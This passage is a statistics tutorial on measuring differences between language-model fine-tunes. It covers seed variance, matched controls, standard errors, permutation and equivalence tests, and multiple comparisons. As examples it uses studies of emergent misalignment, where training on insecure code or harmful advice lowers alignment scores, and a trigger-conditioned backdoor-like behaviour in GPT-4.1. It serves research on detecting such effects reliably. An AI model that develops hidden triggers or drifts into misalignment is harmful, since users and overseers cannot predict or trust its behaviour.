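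Measuring one fine-tune repeatedly doesn't show how much fine-tunes vary. *SHARD* (2026) describes a safety-training method that was too expensive to repeat with several seeds on every model, so the experimenters sampled new replies from the same trained weights five times. The paper acknowledges that this doesn't replace retraining. Repeating a token reading would be even less useful, because the result barely changes.

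Results from many seeds still support a claim only about what varied between the runs. A claim about safety manuals in general needs several collections of manuals, and preferably more than one base model, because five seeds on one collection support a claim only about that collection. Lazic and colleagues similarly point out that comparing outbred mice with inbred mice requires several strains of each, however many mice there are in a strain. Averaging over seeds also can't remove the effect of a setting that is the same in every run, such as the learning rate. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) recommends showing how the result changes under other settings.

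### What a control fine-tune has to match

The base model is a poor control, because fine-tuning on harmless data can also change behaviour. In *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, Kaplan (2026) trained Qwen3.5-9B on 6,000 medical questions with subtly harmful answers. The base model refused 87% of harmful requests, the fine-tune refused 62%, and a control fine-tune trained on correct answers refused 79%. The harmful answers therefore seem to account for about 16 points of the 25-point drop, but these rates are imprecise because they come from only 35 requests.

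Kaplan's control used the same questions in the same order, the same number of examples, and the same training settings, so only the answers differed.

Controls need replication as much as the other fine-tunes do. If five safety-trained models are compared with one control, any peculiarity of that control's training run affects every comparison, and training more safety models does not remove it.

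### The variance of a preference gap

Let $y_{gfp}$ be the logit difference of fine-tune $f$ in group $g$ on prompt $p$. It can be written as a sum of four parts:

$$y_{gfp}=\mu_g+\pi_p+r_{gf}+e_{gfp}$$

Here $\mu_g$ is the average for that kind of training, and $\pi_p$ is the effect of the prompt on every model. The run effect $r_{gf}$ shifts one fine-tune on all prompts, and $e_{gfp}$ is whatever is particular to that fine-tune on that prompt. Call the standard deviations of the last two $\sigma_r$ and $\sigma_e$. If each group has $F$ independently trained fine-tunes and all of them get the same $P$ prompts, $\pi_p$ cancels from the preference gap, and the variance of the gap is

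$$\operatorname{Var}(\text{gap})=\frac{2\sigma_r^2}{F}+\frac{2\sigma_e^2}{FP}$$

The first term shrinks only when the researcher trains more models. The second shrinks with more models or more prompts. Suppose $\sigma_r^2$ is 0.075 and $\sigma_e^2$ is 1:

| Fine-tunes per group | Prompts | Between-run term | Run-by-prompt term | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 20 | 0.0300 | 0.0200 | 0.224 |
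| 5 | 200 | 0.0300 | 0.0020 | 0.179 |
| 5 | 800 | 0.0300 | 0.0005 | 0.175 |
| 20 | 50 | 0.0075 | 0.0020 | 0.097 |
| 20 | 200 | 0.0075 | 0.0005 | 0.089 |

With five fine-tunes per group, increasing the prompts from 200 to 800 hardly reduces the standard error, and even unlimited prompts would leave it at 0.173. The second and fourth rows both use 1,000 readings per group, but spreading them over 20 fine-tunes instead of five nearly halves the standard error. Training a model takes far more compute than reading its logits, so most researchers will have plenty of prompts and too few models.

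Too few prompts can still make runs look more different than they are. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned one model on risky financial advice under several learning-rate schedules. They looked for runs that scored better on alignment than others despite fitting the training data more closely. The largest such difference was 16 to 17 points out of 100 on 24 questions, but only about 1.5 to 4 points on sets of 200 or more. Much of the apparent difference between runs therefore came from the run-by-prompt term.

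The formula describes the gap on these particular prompts. If the effect of the manuals varies from prompt to prompt, with standard deviation $\sigma_\delta$, a claim about prompts in general needs a third term, $\sigma_\delta^2/P$, which shrinks only with more prompts. Leaving out either source of variation can make a difference look more certain than it is. Sellam and colleagues compared two ways of reducing gender bias in BERT, an older language model, using 25 training runs of each and test sentences about 60 occupations. The difference had a p-value (the probability of a result at least this extreme if there were no real effect) of 0.005 when they allowed only for variation between runs, 0.053 when they allowed only for variation between occupations, and 0.132 when they allowed for both.

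The method is a bootstrap, which repeatedly draws a new set of runs and a new set of test items from the data, with replacement. It works well with 25 runs, but with five its intervals are too narrow.

### Ten fine-tunes, worked through

Suppose the researcher trains five models on safety manuals and five on control data, each with a different seed. For each model, the researcher averages the logit difference for stopping the machine over the same 200 prompts.

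| Group | Average for each fine-tune | Mean | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety manuals | 0.9, 0.2, 0.7, 0.4, 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.085 |
| Control | 0.1, 0.5, −0.2, 0.4, 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.075 |

The preference gap is 0.3. Its standard error comes from the ten averages alone:

$$\text{SE}=\sqrt{\frac{0.085}{5}+\frac{0.075}{5}}\approx 0.18$$

The spread of the averages already includes both $\sigma_r$ and $\sigma_e$, so we don't need to estimate them separately. For a 95% interval, we multiply the standard error by 2.31 instead of the usual 1.96, because five runs per group give only a rough estimate of the spread. The interval runs from −0.11 to 0.71, so the effect of the manuals on the odds of stopping the machine may have been anywhere between a slight decrease and a doubling. The ratio of the gap to its standard error, called $t$, is 1.7, which gives a p-value of about 0.13.

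A researcher who ignores which fine-tune each reading came from will make this weak result look conclusive. Each group has 5 × 200 = 1,000 readings. If these have a standard deviation of 2, treating them as independent gives a standard error of $\sqrt{4/1000+4/1000}\approx0.089$ and a $t$ of 3.4, for a p-value below 0.001.

Pairing the readings by prompt makes this worse. Miller recommends subtracting one model's score from the other's on each question, which removes variation due to question difficulty. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) extends the method to more than two models. If the researcher averages each group's readings on each prompt, subtracts one average from the other, and tests the 200 differences, the run effects shift all 200 equally and don't add to their spread. With $\sigma_e^2=1$ and an effect that is the same on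 every prompt, the standard error would be 0.045 and $t$ would be 6.7. That result is correct for these ten models but isn't evidence about the next model that someone trains on the manuals.

A permutation test reaches a similar conclusion to the first analysis without assuming that the run averages follow a bell curve. If the manuals had no effect, any five of the ten averages could equally well have been the safety group. Of the 252 ways to choose those five, 44 give a gap of at least 0.3 in either direction, so the p-value is 44/252, or about 0.17. Some of these 44 splits tie with the real one at exactly 0.3, and a program that compares unrounded decimals can wrongly leave them out.

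The number of possible splits also limits how small the p-value can be. With three fine-tunes per group there are only 20 splits, so a two-sided p-value can't be below 0.10, however large the gap. With four per group the minimum is 0.03, and with five it is 0.008.

### How many runs a gap of 0.3 needs

The formula for the number of sampled responses also works for fine-tunes, with the variance between run averages, $\sigma^2$, in place of each $p(1-p)$. For a true gap $\Delta$, the number needed per group is roughly

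$$n=\frac{2\,(z_{\alpha/2}+z_{\beta})^2\,\sigma^2}{\Delta^2}$$

If the true gap is 0.3 and $\sigma^2=0.08$, the average of the two variances, about 14 runs per group give an 80% chance of detecting the gap at the 5% level. A $t$-test needs one more run per group because it has to estimate $\sigma$. With five runs per group, the chance is about 30%.

A study this small also overestimates the effects it detects. The standard error is 0.18, so only an observed gap above 0.41 would be significant. If the true gap is 0.3, every significant estimate in the right direction is too large by more than a third.

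The estimate of 14 runs per group is uncertain because ten runs don't determine $\sigma$ very well. A 95% interval for $\sigma$ goes from 0.19 to 0.54, which corresponds to 7 to 51 runs per group. A pilot study with two or three seeds would give an even wider interval.

Sometimes there is only one safety-trained model, for example because it was too expensive to train another. It can still be compared with several controls. *A statistical method for single sample analysis of HumanMethylation450 array data*, a paper on genetic tests of individual patients, gives the formula, which neuropsychologists developed for comparing one patient with a small control group. The paper's test treats the single case $x^*$ as a possible further member of the control group, whose $n$ scores have mean $\bar x$ and standard deviation $s$:

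$$t=\frac{x^*-\bar x}{s\sqrt{(n+1)/n}}$$

For the controls, $\bar x$ is 0.2 and the denominator is 0.30. With five controls, $t$ has to exceed 2.78 for a two-sided test at the 5% level, so a single safety-trained model would have to score above 0.2 + 2.78 × 0.30 = 1.03 to differ significantly from them. None of the five safety-trained models did. The simpler rule of 1.96 standard deviations above the control mean would put the cutoff at 0.74, below the 0.9 that one run scored. That rule is too lenient because it treats the standard deviation of five controls as if it were known exactly. *A taste for words and sounds*, a case study of a person who tastes words, gives this reason for avoiding it with small control groups.

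If the researcher had predicted the direction before training, a one-sided test would lower the cutoff from 1.03 to 0.84, and 0.9 would pass. This is valid only if the 0.9 model is the only one trained, not the highest of five runs. A simpler criterion, which Tang, Anand and Paulo used in their study of animal preferences, is to score above the highest control. With five controls, a model that doesn't differ from them would do this one time in six.

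### How much fine-tunes vary in practice

Published results on run-to-run variation range from barely noticeable to larger than any effect in the study. Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026), in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, provide an example of the second kind. They fine-tuned a 35-billion-parameter Qwen model to reason in Greek and built several new datasets to improve its accuracy. Then they retrained one configuration with nothing changed but the seed:

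| Seed | Accuracy (%) | No answer in the requested form (%) | Median length of reasoning (words) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 42 | 76.2 | 10 | 132 |
| 43 | 68.7 | 41 | 148 |
| 44 | 76.4 | 3 | 152 |

The range of 7.7 points was larger than every effect they had been interpreting, and they withdrew five conclusions. The standard deviation of 4.4 was about twice the sampling error from using 1,000 questions. But some measures barely varied. All three models reasoned almost entirely in Greek, and their reasoning varied in length by only 20 words. Researchers therefore have to estimate $\sigma$ for each measure they use, since stable accuracy doesn't guarantee a stable logit difference, or the reverse.

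One accuracy effect survived, a 6.9-point difference linked to a second phase of training. It is smaller than the 7.7-point gap between two seeds, but Kirouane and Petrocheilos estimated it from 15 separately trained models, with a permutation p-value of 0.0008. Averaging over many runs can establish an effect that is too small to establish from a single pair.

Variation also depends on the task. Zhou, Savova and Wang (2025), in *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds on Fine-Tuning*, trained RoBERTa-large, a language model from 2019, with five random seeds on each of 13 benchmark tasks. The standard deviation of accuracy was 0.07 points on a test of whether two questions are duplicates and 18 points on a small test of whether one sentence implies another. (The paper calls these figures variances, but its formula includes a square root.) Average accuracy on the second test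 was 69.6%, which would fit three runs at around 84% and two that did no better than guessing. *Persuasion Index* (2026) reports a similar pattern with the same family of models, including one run out of ten that never correctly identified a positive example.

Averages can be stable across runs while individual answers change. On a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, accuracy varied by under 3 points between seeds in Zhou and colleagues' experiments, but any two runs gave the same answer to only 79% of the questions. This variation in answers is the run-by-prompt term, and it is a reason not to interpret the preference gap on a single prompt.

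In *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025) measured something closer to preference. They trained two models with three seeds each and tested for 32 cognitive biases, such as choosing a higher number after seeing a high number in the question. The bias scores varied slightly more between seeds than factual knowledge did. The base model mattered much more, since models with the same base had more similar biases than models that shared only their fine-tuning data. The variation between seeds was therefore modest here, but a result from one base model may not hold for another.

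### Effects that appear only for some seeds

In the ten-run example, each run is a little above or below its group's average, but some effects of training appear fully in some runs and not at all in others. Betley, Cocola and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 to act like a US president when given a string of digits containing that president's number, such as 16. They then tested it on presidents left out of training. With some seeds the model went from chance to perfect accuracy during the second pass through the data, and with others it never learned the pattern. The training loss, which measures how well a model fits its training data, showed no matching jump, so a researcher could not tell from the loss which runs had succeeded.

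A mean and standard deviation describe results like this poorly. If half of all seeds succeed, three runs have a one in four chance of all succeeding or all failing, in which case the researcher will see no variation. Plotting or listing every run, as in the ten-run example, is easy and would reveal the split if there are enough runs.

Emergent misalignment may be partly of this kind. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) fine-tuned 12 open models on insecure code and, as a control, on secure code, using two seeds. An AI judge scored the replies for alignment from 0 to 10. The table shows the gap between each insecure fine-tune and its control for every model with a significant gap on at least one seed. Asterisks mark significant gaps.

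| Model | Seed 100 | Seed 200 |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 3.06* | 4.42* |
| Qwen3-235B | 1.02* | 1.21* |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.99 | 2.06* |
| DeepSeek-V3.1-Base | 1.34 | 2.29* |
| Qwen3-30B-Base | 0.34 | 1.00* |

Only two of the 12 models had a significant gap on both seeds, and three more had one on a single seed. A study with one seed could have reported two affected models or five. But significance on only one seed doesn't establish that the effect is present in one run and absent in the other. Llama's gap on the first seed was 0.99, almost the same as Qwen3-235B's 1.02, but only Qwen3-235B's counted as significant. Two seeds are also too few to estimate how often another seed would show the effect.

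Other results suggest that run-to-run variation is small when the effect is large. Kaplan repeated the fine-tune on harmful medical advice with a second seed, and the share of aligned answers to questions about self-interest fell by 12.4 points instead of 12.1. *Do Language Models Know What Not to Say?* (2026), whose measure is closer to a token reading, describes GPT-2 models fine-tuned to strengthen a preference for one grammatical construction over another. Over five seeds the preference shifted by 0.66 to 0.84, while in control fine-tunes it shifted by −0.02 to 0.06. The gap of 0.70 is about 20 standard errors from zero, so even one run of each kind would probably have been enough to detect it. A gap is harder to judge when it is about as large as the spread between runs, and a researcher can't know whether it is without training at least a few models twice.

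### Shared seeds

Many researchers train each fine-tune and its control with the same seed. Both models start from the same initial values and, if the datasets have the same length, are trained on their examples in the same order. The right analysis is to subtract the control's result from the fine-tune's in each pair and treat the differences as the data. Whether this helps depends on how strongly the paired results are correlated.

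In the ten-run example, suppose the first safety-trained model shares a seed with the first control, the second with the second, and so on. The differences are 0.8, −0.3, 0.9, 0.0 and 0.1. Their mean is still 0.3, but the 95% interval widens to −0.35 to 0.95. If the highest safety-trained model had instead shared a seed with the highest control, and so on down, the differences would be 0.4, 0.3, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.4, with an interval from 0.18 to 0.42. Because the pairing alone can change whether the interval includes zero, the pairs have to come from the training set-up and never from the results.

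Sellam and colleagues took 25 BERT models from different pretraining runs and trained each one further to reduce gender bias. The original models' bias scores ranged from 0.1 to 0.7 and the retrained models' from 0.0 to 0.4, so the two groups overlapped, but pairing each model with its retrained version still revealed the effect. Bias fell in most pairs, and the average reduction of 0.16 had a p-value of 0.001.

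Treating runs that share a seed as independent is usually cautious, because a positive correlation between them makes the true standard error of the difference smaller than the calculated one. A negative correlation makes it larger, as in the GPT-2 experiment, which used the same five seeds to train some models to strengthen the preference and others to weaken it. The five seeds ranked in the same order by size of increase and by size of decrease. The standard error of the difference between the two groups is 0.053 when calculated from pairs but 0.039 when the runs are treated as independent.

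A seed may also affect different models in the same way. In Schreiber and Goldstein's table, seed 200 gives a larger gap than seed 100 in all five rows. That could be chance, since five independent rows would all show the larger gap for the same seed one time in 16. But if a seed puts the training examples in the same order for every model, an unlucky order could affect them all, and the five rows would amount to fewer than five independent pieces of evidence.

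Training a model and its control with the same seed doesn't seem to rule out training randomness as a cause of the gap between them. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) introduce a benchmark called EMERGE and apply it to eight models fine-tuned on 13 datasets, with one seed throughout. They conclude that a difference between a model and its control can't come from training randomness, because both have the same seed. But the two models train on different text, so the same seed can affect them differently, and results from one seed can't show how much the difference would change with another. Schreiber and Goldstein also measure gaps from a control, and their gap for DeepSeek-V3.1 changed by 1.36 points between two seeds.

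Domingues and colleagues say that their error bars leave out variation between training seeds. They rank the models by average susceptibility over the 13 datasets, on a scale where 1 is the worst possible. Qwen3-8B scores 0.236 and Gemma-3-12B scores 0.220, and they count the two as different because the intervals don't overlap. If the score of a single fine-tune varied between seeds with a standard deviation of only 0.05, the difference between two such averages would have a standard error of 0.02, which is larger than the 0.016 gap between these models. The top and bottom of the ranking (0.565 and 0.001) are far enough apart that variation between seeds is unlikely to explain the difference.

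### Variation that remains when the seed is fixed

Two training runs with the same seed can also come out differently. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) cites several studies in which models diverged even though every seed was the same, because the graphics processors performed calculations in a different order. Computers round after each step, so $(a+b)+c$ can differ slightly from $a+(b+c)$, and a tiny early difference can grow during training. Recording the seed is good practice, but it doesn't guarantee that someone else can reproduce the fine-tune.

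Rounding also affects the measured logit gap. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) explains that small changes in logits can alter which token a model picks when the top candidates are nearly tied. The effect is larger in 16-bit formats than in 32-bit ones. In bfloat16, a common 16-bit format, numbers between 16 and 32 are 0.125 apart, so a logit difference of 0.1 on one prompt may be entirely due to rounding. Over 200 prompts, such errors mostly average out. Computing the final layer in 32-bit precision avoids most of this problem.

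Kaplan found that measurements of the same unmodified model varied by up to about 3 percentage points between server instances. These differences don't necessarily average out. If all the safety-trained models run on one machine and all the controls on another, any difference between the machines becomes part of the preference gap. Running both groups on the same machine with the same software and batch size removes most of this difference.

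Kaplan also checked the instrument by sampling every model's replies twice and comparing the two samples, which should differ only by chance. For self-interest, the 95% interval excluded zero in 2 of 40 models, as expected. This check is useful for sampled behaviour, but it can't detect variation between fine-tunes because both samples come from the same weights. The equivalent check for a claim about training is to split the control fine-tunes into two groups and compare the groups.

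### Testing several gaps

A researcher can test for a gap in token readings in many ways. They may have four pairs of words, two ways of handling length, several prompt formats and more than one kind of training data. Twenty independent tests at the 5% level have a 64% chance of producing at least one false alarm.

*evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing models, offers two standard corrections for this and applies them to all the comparisons that were run, not only those someone chose to report. Suppose five kinds of training data give p-values of 0.004, 0.018, 0.028, 0.20 and 0.60. Holm's method, which limits the chance of even one false alarm, compares the smallest with 0.05/5, the next with 0.05/4 and so on, and stops at the first p-value above its threshold. Only 0.004 passes. The Benjamini-Hochberg method, which limits the expected share of false alarms among the results declared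 significant, compares the $k$-th smallest with $0.05k/5$, and here the first three pass. Holm's method suits a study in which any single positive result would lead to action, and Benjamini-Hochberg suits a search for candidates to test again.

When several kinds of training are compared with the same controls, the tests are not independent. If the five controls happen to score low, every other group will appear to have a positive gap. Training extra controls is an efficient remedy because each one improves every comparison.

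Adding seeds until the result becomes significant is another form of multiple testing, because each look at the data is another chance of a false alarm. Researchers should fix the number of runs, the token pair, the prompts and the main comparison before training. If an early look suggests a better measure, it is safest to test that measure on new data. Kaplan ran a preliminary test of seven kinds of behaviour, then retested the two that had moved most with new questions. On self-interest, the drop shrank from about 18 points to 12. Researchers should expect some shrinkage whenever they select a measure because it showed a large effect.

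### Why a null result does not show equality

The interval in the ten-run example includes zero, so the data are compatible with safety manuals having no effect on the preference. They are also compatible with an effect that doubles the odds, so they don't establish that the manuals have no effect. To support that claim, a researcher has to decide in advance the largest gap that would count as negligible and then show that the real gap is smaller.

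Kaplan reports this as the smallest range centered on zero that contains the whole 90% interval. A 90% interval is right because the test checks each end of the range separately at the 5% level. For the ten fine-tunes, the 90% interval is −0.03 to 0.63, so the strongest conclusion they support is that the gap is probably no larger than 0.63 in either direction. Kaplan also reports the smallest change that the measurement would detect 80% of the time, which is about 2.8 standard errors. That would be 0.50 here, or about 0.57 after allowing for the small number of runs.

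Showing that a gap is negligible can take many more fine-tunes than detecting a gap. If the true gap were zero and $\sigma^2$ were again 0.08, about 15 fine-tunes per group would give an 80% chance of ruling out gaps larger than 0.3. Ruling out gaps larger than 0.1 with the same probability would take about 137 per group.

A tight interval around zero applies only to the setting the researcher measured. When 75% of the medical answers in the training data were harmful, Kaplan's fine-tune differed from its control on self-interest by 1.2 points (interval −3.2 to 1.4) if it reasoned before answering. With reasoning switched off, the same fine-tune's rate of aligned answers was 30 points lower than the control's.
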